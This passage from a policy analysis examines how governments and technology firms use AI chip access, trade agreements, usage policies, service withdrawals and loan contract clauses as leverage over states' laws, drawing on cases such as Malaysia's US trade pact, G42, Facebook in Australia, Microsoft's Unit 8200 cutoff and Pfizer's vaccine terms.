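| 5.3, other trade pacts | If a new pact jeopardises essential US interests and talks fail, the United States may end the agreement and restore its April 2025 tariff | If the United States thinks a new pact undermines the agreement or threatens its security, it may end the agreement |

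The words "in fact" matter most in Article 3.1. A tax can apply to every company above a certain size and still fall almost entirely on American ones, because the largest online companies are American. A tax like Britain's could be challenged under this wording even though it never mentions nationality.

Article 3.4 limits what a government can find out about an AI system. A regulator in either country could demand source code while investigating a particular company, but it could not require every foreign developer to hand over its code before entering the market. Malaysia's procurement exception lets a ministry ask for more when it is the customer. For example, it could refuse to buy a system unless the supplier deposited the code with a third party. Cambodia has no such exception, so it could do the same only if it successfully argued that the terms of a government purchase are not "a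 condition for doing business in its territory".

The same article forbids governments from making American companies use or prefer a particular technology. A law requiring foreign cloud firms to run a locally controlled model could therefore violate the article.

Malaysia accepted stricter terms on export controls than Cambodia did. It hosts many data centres and assembles and tests many of the world's chips, so American officials worry that restricted hardware passes through it to China. Cambodia has little of either industry. Malaysia must ensure that its companies do not "backfill" US controls by selling what American companies may not. In return, the United States "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its own export controls. This provision, which is almost identical in Cambodia's agreement, does not commit the United States to anything, and no other provision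 in either agreement connects a country's cooperation to its supply of chips.

China noticed the difference in obligations, and in November 2025 its commerce ministry told Malaysian officials that it had grave concerns about parts of the agreement. Complying with an American condition can therefore harm Malaysia's relations with its largest trading partner, which raises C, the cost of giving way.

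### The tariff ruling and what replaced it

Malaysia signed the agreement to limit US tariffs on its goods. The April 2025 order had set the rate at 24 per cent, and the agreement kept it at the 19 per cent Malaysia had obtained that August, with exemptions for some goods. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind these tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling also removed the legal basis for the specific penalty in Article 5.3, which was to restore the April 2025 rate.

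Within hours Trump imposed a 10 per cent tariff on imports from almost everywhere under another law, which allows such tariffs for only 150 days. During those months, countries that had promised the United States nothing faced the same basic rate as Malaysia, so Malaysia gained very little from having signed an agreement.

The administration then began rebuilding the threat under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which permits tariffs after an investigation finds that a foreign practice is unreasonable and harms US commerce. In March it opened investigations into excess factory capacity in 16 economies, including Malaysia and Cambodia (Federal Register, 2026). The Trade Representative's office said it wanted to address many of the same issues as the cancelled tariffs, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026).

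By July Malaysia had a 10 per cent US tariff rate, lower than its neighbours'. But Yusof (2026), in *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*, reported that it depended on promised reforms against forced labour. In the October agreement, Malaysia made one such promise, to ban imports made with forced labour within two years of the agreement taking effect.

In late November the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) ruled against 14 of the economies. They face proposed duties of 15 to 20 per cent (The Star, *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). Malaysia denied that it had excess capacity and said it would keep negotiating, with an update due by the end of March 2027 (Xinhua, *Malaysia rejects U.S. excess-capacity claims*, 2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, complained that the United States had promised 19 per cent (Malaysiakini,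 *'You promised us 19pct'*, 2026).

The agreement gives Johari little to rely on. Article 7.4 lets either side impose additional tariffs to counter unfair trade practices or protect its economic security. The new investigation concerns factories, so Malaysia cannot settle it by keeping its promises on digital taxes or source code. Signing has therefore lowered p, the chance of punishment, much less than Malaysia expected.

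Malaysia has probably not ratified the agreement. It takes effect 60 days after the two governments exchange notices that they have completed their legal procedures, and neither appears to have announced an exchange. In November Malaysia was still arguing that it deserved credit for being among the first to sign.

Signing the agreement has not stopped Malaysia from regulating American AI. In January 2026, it temporarily blocked Elon Musk's chatbot Grok after users had produced millions of sexualised images of real people. Warren's letter lists Malaysia among the countries that acted quickly. A footnote in the agreement says that Malaysia may regulate in the public interest, while Cambodia's agreement has no such footnote.

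### Chips as payment

The most detailed bargain over AI itself is with the United Arab Emirates. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company chaired by the country's national security adviser, wanted advanced American chips but also had Huawei equipment and investments in Chinese companies. US officials pressed it to choose between the chips and its Chinese ties. G42 began removing the equipment and said in early 2024 that it had sold its Chinese holdings. That April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under security terms that the two governments had helped negotiate.

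The next administration asked for investment as well. When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the Emirates agreed on a large AI campus there. The White House said the Emirates would align its national security rules more closely with American ones, guard against the diversion of chips, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The department can attach terms to each new licence, much as a lender can set conditions for each instalment of a loan.

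The G42 case is the best evidence that access to AI technology can change a dependent state's conduct. G42 gave up suppliers and investments it had chosen freely while it was waiting for chips. The Emirates had resisted similar terms in 2021, when it suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly because the United States wanted Huawei out of the Emirati phone network. But removing Chinese equipment from one company's data centres costs much less than rebuilding a national phone network, so the chips may not have been a stronger incentive than the jets. The Emirates also had its own reasons to side with the United States on AI, and it could pay for what it wanted. A small state without oil wealth could give up Chinese suppliers, but it could not pay as the Emirates could.

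The United States made a narrower demand of Malaysia, whose trade minister said in March 2025 that it had been asked to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. In early July Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted limits on AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand to prevent smuggling to China. Ten days later Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips. The timing suggests that Malaysia acted to protect its supply, although tariff talks were also under way. By introducing the permit rule, Malaysia had started doing part of what Article 5.2 calls for before it signed the agreement, so counting that article as a new concession would overstate what the tariff achieved.

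In another episode, Malaysia seems to have acted in anticipation of US demands. In May 2025, a week after the United States warned that using Huawei AI chips could break its export controls, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy thousands of them. The next day the minister's office withdrew the remarks without explaining why, and the trade ministry described the project as private.

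### A price list that never took effect

For a few months in early 2025, the United States had published terms for access to advanced AI chips. The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January, divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and about twenty other countries under arms embargoes could buy practically none. Every other country faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with small orders exempt. A government in the middle tier could double its cap by signing an arrangement with the United States to align its export controls and technology security.

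Estonia and Greece were in the middle tier, although both belong to NATO and the EU. Neither was likely to want 50,000 advanced chips by 2027, so the cap would have constrained them less than it would have constrained the Emirates. But the rule also restricted the export of the weights of the most advanced closed models, which could have affected whether an American company was willing to run its best model in a local data centre.

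The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule, so nobody knows how many governments would have signed. The caps were unpopular with allies, but they offered every country in a tier the same terms. Without them, each government has to negotiate its own terms, which favors those that can offer energy, capital or bases. States with none of these had more to gain from published terms.

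In July 2025 Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, and the government helps to promote and finance those it selects. Its stated aim is to reduce other countries' reliance on technology from America's adversaries. The programme relies on rewards and does not require buyers to repeal any laws. But buying the whole package creates dependence, because it gives the US government several ways to interrupt a ministry's service and leaves the ministry with fewer parts to fall back on.

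The United States imposes its newest condition through data centre owners. Since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad because they could not import them. A data centre in Malaysia may now have to choose between its Chinese customers and its next shipment from Nvidia. The rule works without any Malaysian legislation, so a Malaysian government that disliked it could not end it by repealing a law.

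### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign. Greece, Qatar and the Emirates followed, and India joined in February 2026. Members say they will cooperate on investment, protect sensitive technology and reduce "coercive dependencies", which in practice mostly means dependence on China.

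The declaration is not binding. It guarantees members neither a quantity of chips nor access to any model, and it sets no penalty for buying from Huawei. A signature is therefore weak evidence of leverage, particularly from countries like Japan that had already restricted technology exports to China. Membership also did not visibly protect members in June 2026, when the American order cut off users in Singapore, Greece and Britain along with everyone else.

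Membership could become more valuable if the United States used it to decide which countries count as trusted partners. The G7 discussed a trusted-partner category after the June cutoff but did not agree on it. If access to restricted models came to depend on signing the declaration, which is now voluntary, a small state that had not signed would have little time to object.

### What China asks for

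Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba give away much of the country's best AI by publishing model weights under licences that let a foreign government use, copy and alter them. The licences set no conditions on that government's laws. China could still attach demands to future versions, technical support or hardware.

Chinese equipment often comes with a loan, and the loans have political terms. *How China Lends* (Gelpern et al., 2021) examined 100 contracts between Chinese state lenders and governments in 24 developing countries. Every contract in the sample from the China Development Bank, one of the largest lenders, treated a break in diplomatic relations with China as a default. More than 90 per cent of all the contracts let the lender cancel and demand immediate repayment after a significant change of law or policy. The sample covers infrastructure of all kinds and has little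 on AI in particular, but a government that borrows to build a Huawei data centre may well face similar clauses.

The Chinese government's firmest demand concerns Taiwan and applies to every state that wants normal relations with China. When Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021, China blocked Lithuanian goods. China also wants diplomatic support for its views on AI. In July 2025 it proposed hosting a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and a small state could easily join as a favour.

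No well-documented public case shows China demanding a particular law or vote in exchange for access to an AI model. This may be because China has shown restraint, because it has little to withhold once a model's weights are public, or because such demands are kept secret. Most of the contracts that Gelpern and colleagues examined had confidentiality clauses. China would have more leverage over a state that relied on Chinese companies to run its models or repair its machines.

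### Do technology companies write the terms?

Senator Warren argues that American companies use trade agreements to escape regulation that they could not defeat in public. In a March 2026 letter, she accused Trump of using tariffs to "bully other countries" into dropping rules that protect their citizens. In July, Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky wrote about the trade pact between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which was under review. The pact already bars governments from demanding source code outside an investigation. In their letter (Office of Jan Schakowsky, 2026), they say that technology lobbyists want to extend this protection to AI model weights, and that doing so would also restrict American regulators.

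In a lobbying submission from October 2025, quoted in Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026), an industry group representing Google and Meta called forced disclosure of source code, model weights and training data a threat to "the cross-border supply of AI services". Stanciuc's *Warren accuses AI firms of using trade deals to escape oversight* (2026) cites an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found nearly identical clauses on digital discrimination in a series of recent US deals. The agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia both contain such clauses.

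It is harder to show that the companies caused the clauses. The group filed its submission in the same month that Malaysia and Cambodia signed, so it is unlikely to have shaped their texts. A source-code ban also appeared before Trump's first term, in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the United States signed in February 2016 and later abandoned. US officials may have copied an old template that they and the companies both liked. Warren and Schakowsky also asked whether officials had promised such clauses in exchange for donations, but offered no evidence that anyone had. The Trade Representative's office did not immediately respond to Reuters.

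The administration argues that the foreign rules are discriminatory, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elizabeth Warren slams Trump for giving ‘special favors’ to Big Tech* (2026). Trump said in August 2025 that such rules give China's largest technology companies "a complete pass". Warren answers that most of the laws apply to any company above a certain size, and the European Commission says the same of its own laws. Both sides have a point about taxes, because a high revenue threshold applies regardless of nationality but mostly affects American companies. The administration's argument is weaker for source code. If Malaysia let a regulator inspect every AI system before release, the rule would treat American and Chinese developers alike, but Article 3.4 would still forbid Malaysia to apply it to the Americans.

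Who first proposed a demand may affect how long it lasts, since a company will still want secrecy after any one trade representative has left office. Otherwise, a small state gains little from knowing where a demand came from. Korean newspapers also asked who was behind the IMF's conditions in 1997.

### Separating AI from tariffs

Negotiations often covered both tariffs and technology, so some of these cases could go in either group. The table sorts them by what the United States offered or threatened to withhold.

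| What the United States offered or threatened | What it asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **AI access** | | |
| Chips for G42 and the Emirates | Removal of Chinese equipment and holdings, safeguards against diversion, investment in the United States | Accepted |
| Chips for Malaysia | Monitoring of shipments that might reach China | Malaysia introduced export permits in July 2025 |
| A higher chip cap under the diffusion rule | Alignment with US export controls | The United States dropped the rule before it took effect |
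| Chip restrictions threatened in August 2025 | Repeal of digital taxes and rules | Britain and the EU refused, and no restrictions are known to have followed |
| AI cooperation with Britain | Changes to its digital tax, online safety and food rules | Britain kept its tax, and talks remain incomplete |
| Chips for data centres, November 2026 | A licence if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Too early to tell |
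| **Tariffs and trade** | | |
| Trade talks with Canada | No digital tax | Canada dropped the tax |
| A 100 per cent tariff threatened in June 2026 | No digital taxes | The EU refused, and Britain offered to discuss its tax |
| A lower tariff for Malaysia | The terms in Articles 3.1 to 5.3 | Signed, probably not ratified |
| A lower tariff for Cambodia | Similar terms, looser on export controls | Signed |

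## Can a technology company change a state's policy by withdrawing service?

A technology company can withhold only what it sells, whereas President Trump could threaten Canada with tariffs. Companies have stopped serving states and public bodies because they objected to a law, because a customer broke their terms of use, or because they feared breaking sanctions.

| Case | What the company withdrew | For how long | What policy changed |
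|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook in Australia, 2021 | News on Facebook | About a week | Australia amended its bill |
| Meta in Canada, 2023 | News on Facebook and Instagram | More than three years so far | None yet |
| Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit, 2025 | Some cloud storage and AI services | No known end | None known |
| Microsoft and the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, 2025 | One official's email account (Microsoft disputes who cut it off) | No known end | The court began replacing Microsoft's office software |
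| Microsoft and Nayara Energy in India, 2025 | Email and other office services | About eight days | None |

### Facebook and the news laws

In early 2021 Australia's parliament was debating a bill to make Facebook and Google pay news publishers. If a platform and a publisher could not agree on a price, an arbitrator would choose between their final offers. In January Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia. Microsoft promptly offered its own search engine, Bing, as a replacement. Google signed deals with publishers instead of leaving.

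Facebook carried out its threat on 18 February, after the lower house had passed the bill but before the Senate had voted, by stopping Australians from seeing or sharing news on its platform. It also took down pages belonging to health departments and emergency services, which it called a mistake. The Wall Street Journal later reported whistleblowers' allegations that Facebook had done this deliberately, which the company denied.

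Five days after the block began, the government agreed to amend the bill and Facebook agreed to restore news, according to DW's *Facebook to restore Australia news pages* (2021). The amendments let platforms avoid the code if they convinced the government that they had made enough deals outside it (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook refriends Australia after last-minute changes to media code* (2021)). They also gave the two sides more time to negotiate. Facebook said it would "retain the ability to decide if news appears on Facebook", according to the International Institute of Communications' *Australian government strikes Facebook compromise* (2021). Parliament adopted the law on 25 February, and Facebook restored news the next day (Inquirer News' *Facebook restores news for Australian users after media bargaining deal* (2021)).

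Publishers did get money, since Facebook reached a deal with Seven West Media on the day of the compromise. But Facebook had escaped automatic arbitration, which mattered in 2024, when its parent company, Meta, said it would not renew its Australian deals. The government then announced plans to charge platforms that refused to make such deals.

Canada passed a similar law, the Online News Act, in June 2023. Meta began blocking news there that August, before the law took effect. The government stopped advertising on Facebook and Instagram but kept the law. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, estimated a year later that news outlets had lost 85 per cent of their engagement on the two platforms.

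Google threatened to remove links to Canadian news, and it got better terms without a lasting block. The government had estimated that its draft rules would cost Google C$172 million a year, but it granted the company an exemption for C$100 million, about 42 per cent less. Search would be a worse product without news links, whereas Meta said news was a very small part of what its users saw. Google therefore had more to lose than Meta by dropping news, and more reason to pay.

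Meta still blocks news in Canada. Politico reported in November 2026 that Canada and Meta had been close to a deal before Canadian trade talks with the United States collapsed in August. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026), Meta had offered, in exchange for an exemption from the act, to restore news, pursue commercial deals with publishers and fund two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money. The culture minister, Marc Miller, would not discuss the talks.

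The blogger howardalaw (2026), in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, argues that the deal would give Meta its exemption for nothing, because Meta already wanted to license news for its AI products. A parliamentary committee has recommended that Canada uphold the act in trade negotiations. In *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), an open letter to Miller, the union Unifor says that any deal worth less than Google's C$100 million a year would be a step backwards.

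If Canada exempts Meta, the block will be only part of the reason. A Meta executive told Politico that US trade talks would "very likely" settle the matter. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, interprets this statement as a pressure tactic. Canada had already dropped its digital tax under threat from Washington. Meta could not get the law changed on its own in three years, and its block has probably become less effective because many publishers have turned to YouTube and TikTok.

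### OpenAI's remark about leaving Europe

On 24 May 2023, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He was particularly concerned that the law might treat ChatGPT as high-risk. The EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, accused the company of attempting blackmail. On 26 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

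The EU adopted the act in 2024 with duties for developers of general-purpose models. OpenAI stayed in the EU and signed the EU's voluntary code for such developers in 2025. The final act did not treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, so OpenAI got some of what it wanted. But Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had been lobbying for this since 2022, as had Google and Microsoft. Altman's remark probably added little to that effort, because few people could believe that OpenAI would give up a market of about 450 million people.

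Regulators have also won concessions from AI companies after a service stopped. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT there for about four weeks. OpenAI restored the service after giving users more information and more control over their data. In July 2024 Meta suspended some AI features in Brazil after the regulator stopped it from training models on Brazilians' posts. The regulator lifted its ban at the end of August, once Meta had agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to object. In both countries the company lost users while the service was down, and the regulator was asking for changes the company could accept.

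### Usage policies as conditions

Every large AI provider publishes a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with its models. A ministry that buys the service usually accepts the policy as part of the contract. For example, Microsoft (2025) said in May 2025 that Israel's defence ministry, like any other customer, was bound by the company's acceptable use policy and AI code of conduct. The code requires human oversight and access controls. Microsoft's standard terms also prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

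A provider's usage policies work like loan conditions, but they apply for as long as the customer uses the service, and the provider can usually change them. OpenAI widened what defence ministries could do when it removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, although it could have narrowed the policy just as easily.

A usage policy limits what a state can do with a product but seldom requires the state to change its laws. If the policy bars a police force from using the product to monitor a whole city's phone calls, the force can look for another supplier, or give up the plan if it finds none. If it gives up, the provider has changed the state's policy, possibly without knowing about the plan.

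Providers sometimes negotiate exceptions. In 2024 Anthropic announced that selected government agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, a use its general policy restricted. It kept its bans on other uses, such as disinformation and weapons design. Such an exception resembles an IMF waiver, except that the provider grants it in advance and no board of member governments votes on it. A small state's intelligence service is less likely to get an exception than an American agency is.

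Providers also publish lists of the countries they serve. OpenAI's list leaves out China and Russia, and in July 2024 the company began blocking developers who connected from unsupported places. Anthropic went further in September 2025 by barring companies more than 50 per cent owned by investors in unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operate. If a small state sold a majority of its national phone company to a Chinese investor, the phone company would lose access to Claude. A finance minister choosing a buyer would have to consider this rule, even though Anthropic did not write it to influence privatisation policy.

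### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had found no breach of its terms in a review that May. It opened a second review on 15 August and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

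Microsoft's president, Smith, explained the decision in a public message to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Smith wrote that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had not looked at the customer's data, which its privacy rules forbade, and had relied on its own financial records, documents and emails. Smith thanked the Guardian for information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself.

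The unit had probably moved the recordings before the cutoff. According to sources quoted in CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance*, as much as 8,000 terabytes of data appeared to have left the Netherlands within days of the August report, and the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented, so it is unclear when the unit had a working replacement. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, recounts that Israeli officials told local media they had backed up the data beforehand and that the cutoff had done no operational damage. Officials had reason to play down any damage, but the seven weeks between the report and the cutoff gave them time to prepare.

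There is no public evidence that Israel stopped recording the calls. Microsoft did stop hosting the recordings, which may have been all it wanted. Employees had protested for about a year, which made the contract embarrassing, and some shareholders were asking questions. Microsoft kept most of the relationship, since the ministry continued to use its other software and cybersecurity services.

Microsoft has lost business because of the cutoff. By May 2026, defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, according to estimates in Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Israel already had a large government cloud contract with both companies, which made switching easier. The defence ministry still wanted to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026, but on a smaller scale.

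In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, and regular reviews of how its policies apply when circumstances change. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that neither Microsoft nor its law firm examined what the unit had stored. A provider that runs an AI model can often check more directly, because it may be able to screen the customer's requests as they arrive.

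A supplier can have more influence when the customer has no time to switch. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that in 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection because Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in the area. Ukraine could not replace Starlink in the middle of an attack. But it kept attacking the Russian fleet and later sank several ships with sea drones.

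### When the customer is the home government

In early 2026, Anthropic tried to hold a more powerful customer, the US Defense Department, to its usage policy. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March the department designated the company a supply chain risk to national security. Gupta reports that the government ended its contracts with Anthropic and that OpenAI stepped in within hours.

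OpenAI said its own agreement with the department also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If so, the dispute was partly over who would interpret those limits. The department did not want a supplier to have a veto, and it could turn to others. By May it had signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put advanced AI on its classified networks.

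Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction from a federal court in California. An appeals court in Washington, hearing a parallel case, declined to suspend the designation. By June Anthropic was talking to the White House again, and Gupta describes reports that its rules for classified military use would differ from its standard ones. That month the government also ordered the company to cut off foreign users of two models.

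The Pentagon could both replace Anthropic and punish it, whereas Israel's defence ministry could replace Microsoft but had no comparable way to punish it. A small state that disagreed with a provider's usage policy would be in a weaker position than either, unless another provider offered an equally good model on looser terms.

### Withdrawal under sanctions law

On 6 February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC), which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions applied at first to the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies that provide services to a sanctioned person risk heavy fines, and their staff risk up to 20 years in prison. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

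Microsoft (2025) gave a different account, telling Danish media that it had stayed in contact with the court from February until the "disconnection of its sanctioned official" but had never suspended services to the ICC itself. The company's president repeated in June that it had not stopped serving the ICC (heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). Microsoft did not say in either statement who disconnected Khan.

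A Microsoft executive later told British MPs that the decision to disconnect Khan's account had been the ICC's, "not Microsoft's". The company then apologised for an inaccuracy in this evidence and asked parliament to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The correction went back to Microsoft's earlier wording, that it had been in contact with the court. Microsoft kept serving the ICC as an institution, but Khan still lost his account, and the ICC has not publicly settled who disconnected it.

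The court responded by looking for other software. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the news site Justice Info, reports that the court confirmed in October 2025 that it was switching from Microsoft Office to OpenDesk, an open-source package developed by a German public company. It was still using Microsoft products months later, and much of its system for managing evidence also comes from American companies. The sanctions slowed the prosecutor's office at first, partly because staff did not know what the law allowed. But the investigations continued, and in July 2025 the judges refused to withdraw the warrant for Netanyahu.

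Most of the pressure came from the US government, and Microsoft would have preferred to keep a customer. Sanctions on individuals did not affect most of the court's systems. A source quoted by Justice Info thought sanctions on the whole institution would interrupt everything from payroll to catering.

The Nayara Energy case in India shows that the pressure can come from outside the provider's home country. Nayara owns a large refinery in Gujarat and thousands of filling stations, and the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49 per cent of Nayara. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Neither company is based in the EU, but Microsoft, which is American, does a great deal of business there.

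Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for the licences and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It also moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the court ruled. India said that it did not recognise unilateral sanctions, and it did not adopt the EU's. The suspension did not change Indian policy, though it alarmed Indian companies that relied on American software. Nayara could turn to a domestic court with power over Microsoft's local business, an option that a customer in a country without a Microsoft office would lack.

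### Pfizer's terms for a scarce vaccine

Software companies have rarely had customers as desperate as governments were for COVID-19 vaccines in early 2021. Pfizer had one of the first effective vaccines and could not make enough for everybody. It asked governments to indemnify it, meaning they would pay if people sued over side effects. Rich governments granted similar protection, so this request was not unusual, but Pfizer also asked some governments to waive sovereign immunity, which normally protects a state and its property from foreign courts.

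In February 2021 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, reported that Pfizer had asked some Latin American governments to put up assets such as embassy buildings and military bases as security against legal costs. Governments responded differently:

- Brazil's health ministry called Pfizer's terms abusive in January 2021. In late February the country's death toll passed 250,000, and in March its congress passed a law allowing the government to accept liability. Brazil ordered 100 million doses that month.
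- Argentina had passed a law in 2020 that indemnified vaccine makers except for negligence, an exception Pfizer would not accept. The government used Russian, Chinese and British vaccines while the dispute continued. In July 2021 it removed the exception by decree and bought 20 million doses.
- South Africa objected to offering state assets, and Pfizer dropped that demand. South Africa still had to indemnify the company.
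- India never granted the indemnity and never bought the vaccine. It had two vaccines that Indian companies were making in large quantities.

*Pfizer's Power* (2021), the American consumer group Public Citizen's study of leaked and published contracts, reports that Brazil waived its immunity, agreed to settle disputes in private arbitration under New York law, and could not penalise Pfizer for late deliveries. Public Citizen campaigns for cheaper medicines, but these terms are in the contract itself.

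This is the clearest evidence that a company can get a state to change its law. All three terms in the earlier condition, p × L > C, favoured Pfizer. Brazil's loss without the vaccine, L, included thousands of lives. The threat was credible, making p high, because Pfizer could sell the same doses elsewhere. C was fairly low, since Brazil would pay only if serious claims arose. Argentina held out longer partly because it had other vaccines, though they often arrived late.

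An AI provider short of computing power could also sell to someone else. But a small state that waits six months for a new model can usually keep using the old one, whereas Brazil had far too few doses of any vaccine.

### When companies have prevailed

Facebook and Pfizer both asked for something narrow that protected their own business. Australia could give Facebook most of what it wanted and still pass its law that week, while Brazil's congress wanted the vaccine and had an urgent reason to vote. Canada was in a harder position because satisfying Meta fully would have meant publicly repealing or severely weakening a law it had just passed, under pressure from a foreign company. Timing may therefore matter as much as size, because amending a draft is politically easier than reversing a law.

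A company can threaten to leave a small market more credibly because it loses little by leaving. OpenAI could not credibly threaten to abandon a market as large as the EU. Meta's threat to cut off news in Canada was credible but not enough, because the harm fell mostly on publishers and readers rather than the government. A state is also harder to pressure when it has alternatives. Microsoft's offer of Bing weakened Google's threat in Australia, Israel had both Amazon and Google, and India had its own vaccines.

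These cases probably understate companies' influence. Companies do not have to carry out threats that succeed, so a list of actual withdrawals overrepresents failures. Google, for example, won its discount in Canada without removing its links. The list also omits any bills that governments shelved because they expected a supplier to object.

An AI provider would have its best chance of changing a small state's policy while a law was still in draft. Suppose the Maldives proposed a bill that included a requirement for AI companies to disclose their training data, and its ministries' only provider said it would not offer its next model there if the requirement became law. Ministers could remove that clause and keep the rest of the bill. If parliament had already passed the law and the ministries had moved to another model, the provider would be closer to Meta's position in Canada.

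## Which contract terms create a supplier's leverage, and which limit it?

When Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli intelligence unit, it relied on terms of use that Israel's defence ministry had accepted. A contract sets out when a supplier may stop service, how much warning it must give and what it must pay if it breaks the contract. Governments publish few of their contracts with AI providers, so the best evidence of how such terms work again comes from loans.

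*How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2022) compares 100 Chinese loan contracts, worth $36.6 billion in total, with 142 contracts between Cameroon and 28 other lenders. The Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank) or the China Development Bank (CDB) was the lender in 84 of the Chinese contracts. The Chinese contracts are the ones the researchers could find in public, so they are not a random sample. But each bank uses much the same form for every borrower, which makes the shares below more informative.

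| Clause | Chinese contracts that have it | What the lender gains |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower must keep the terms secret | All of CDB's and 43% of China Eximbank's, including all of the latter since 2014 | Other creditors and voters cannot see the terms |
| "No Paris Club" | 74% | Its loan stays out of joint debt relief |
| Cross-default | 98% | It can demand full repayment when the borrower defaults on another lender |
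| Change of law or policy | More than 90% | It can cancel the loan and demand full repayment |
| Break in diplomatic relations with China | Six of CDB's eight | The same |
| Special bank account | About 30% | It has cash within reach if the borrower stops paying |

### How a loan clause becomes a hold on policy

A confidentiality clause prevents a government from comparing its terms with a neighbour's and keeps its parliament from seeing conditions it might object to. China Eximbank's clause allows disclosure required by law, so a country could weaken it by legally requiring the publication of all public debt contracts.

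The Paris Club is a group of creditor governments that negotiate debt relief together. It expects a borrower to seek similar relief from its other creditors, but the "no Paris Club" clause commits the borrower not to seek any from the Chinese lender. A government that needs the Club's relief therefore cannot meet both obligations.

Cross-default clauses are standard in commercial lending and appear in every commercial loan in the Cameroon sample. But about half of CDB's contracts extend them to actions against Chinese companies. Under a $1 billion loan to Ecuador in 2010, CDB could declare a default if any Ecuadorian public body took a measure that disadvantaged a Chinese company, unless the measure applied generally. A dispute over one company's mine could therefore put the whole loan at risk.

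Banks originally wrote change-of-law clauses to protect themselves from new sanctions or banking rules. China Eximbank's usual version applies only if a change of law or policy in either country makes it impossible to carry out the contract. Four of its five non-concessional loans go further and let the bank cancel if lending becomes contrary to "any directive of any agency". Gelpern and colleagues point out that such clauses work differently when a state owns the lender, because that state may influence the rule that ends the loan.

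The clause on diplomatic relations is the most openly political. Under it, a borrower that recognised Taiwan could have to repay the entire loan at once. Gelpern and colleagues report that all CDB contracts contain the clause, except those for two loans that CDB made jointly with other Chinese banks.

### Clauses that lenders have used

Gelpern and colleagues did not study enforcement systematically, but they think the courts of a major financial centre would probably not enforce the "no Paris Club" promise. Most of the contracts specify Chinese law and arbitration in China, and the researchers could not predict the result there. A lender that controls a special account can still threaten to seize the money without going to court, and even an unenforceable clause may make a finance minister cautious.

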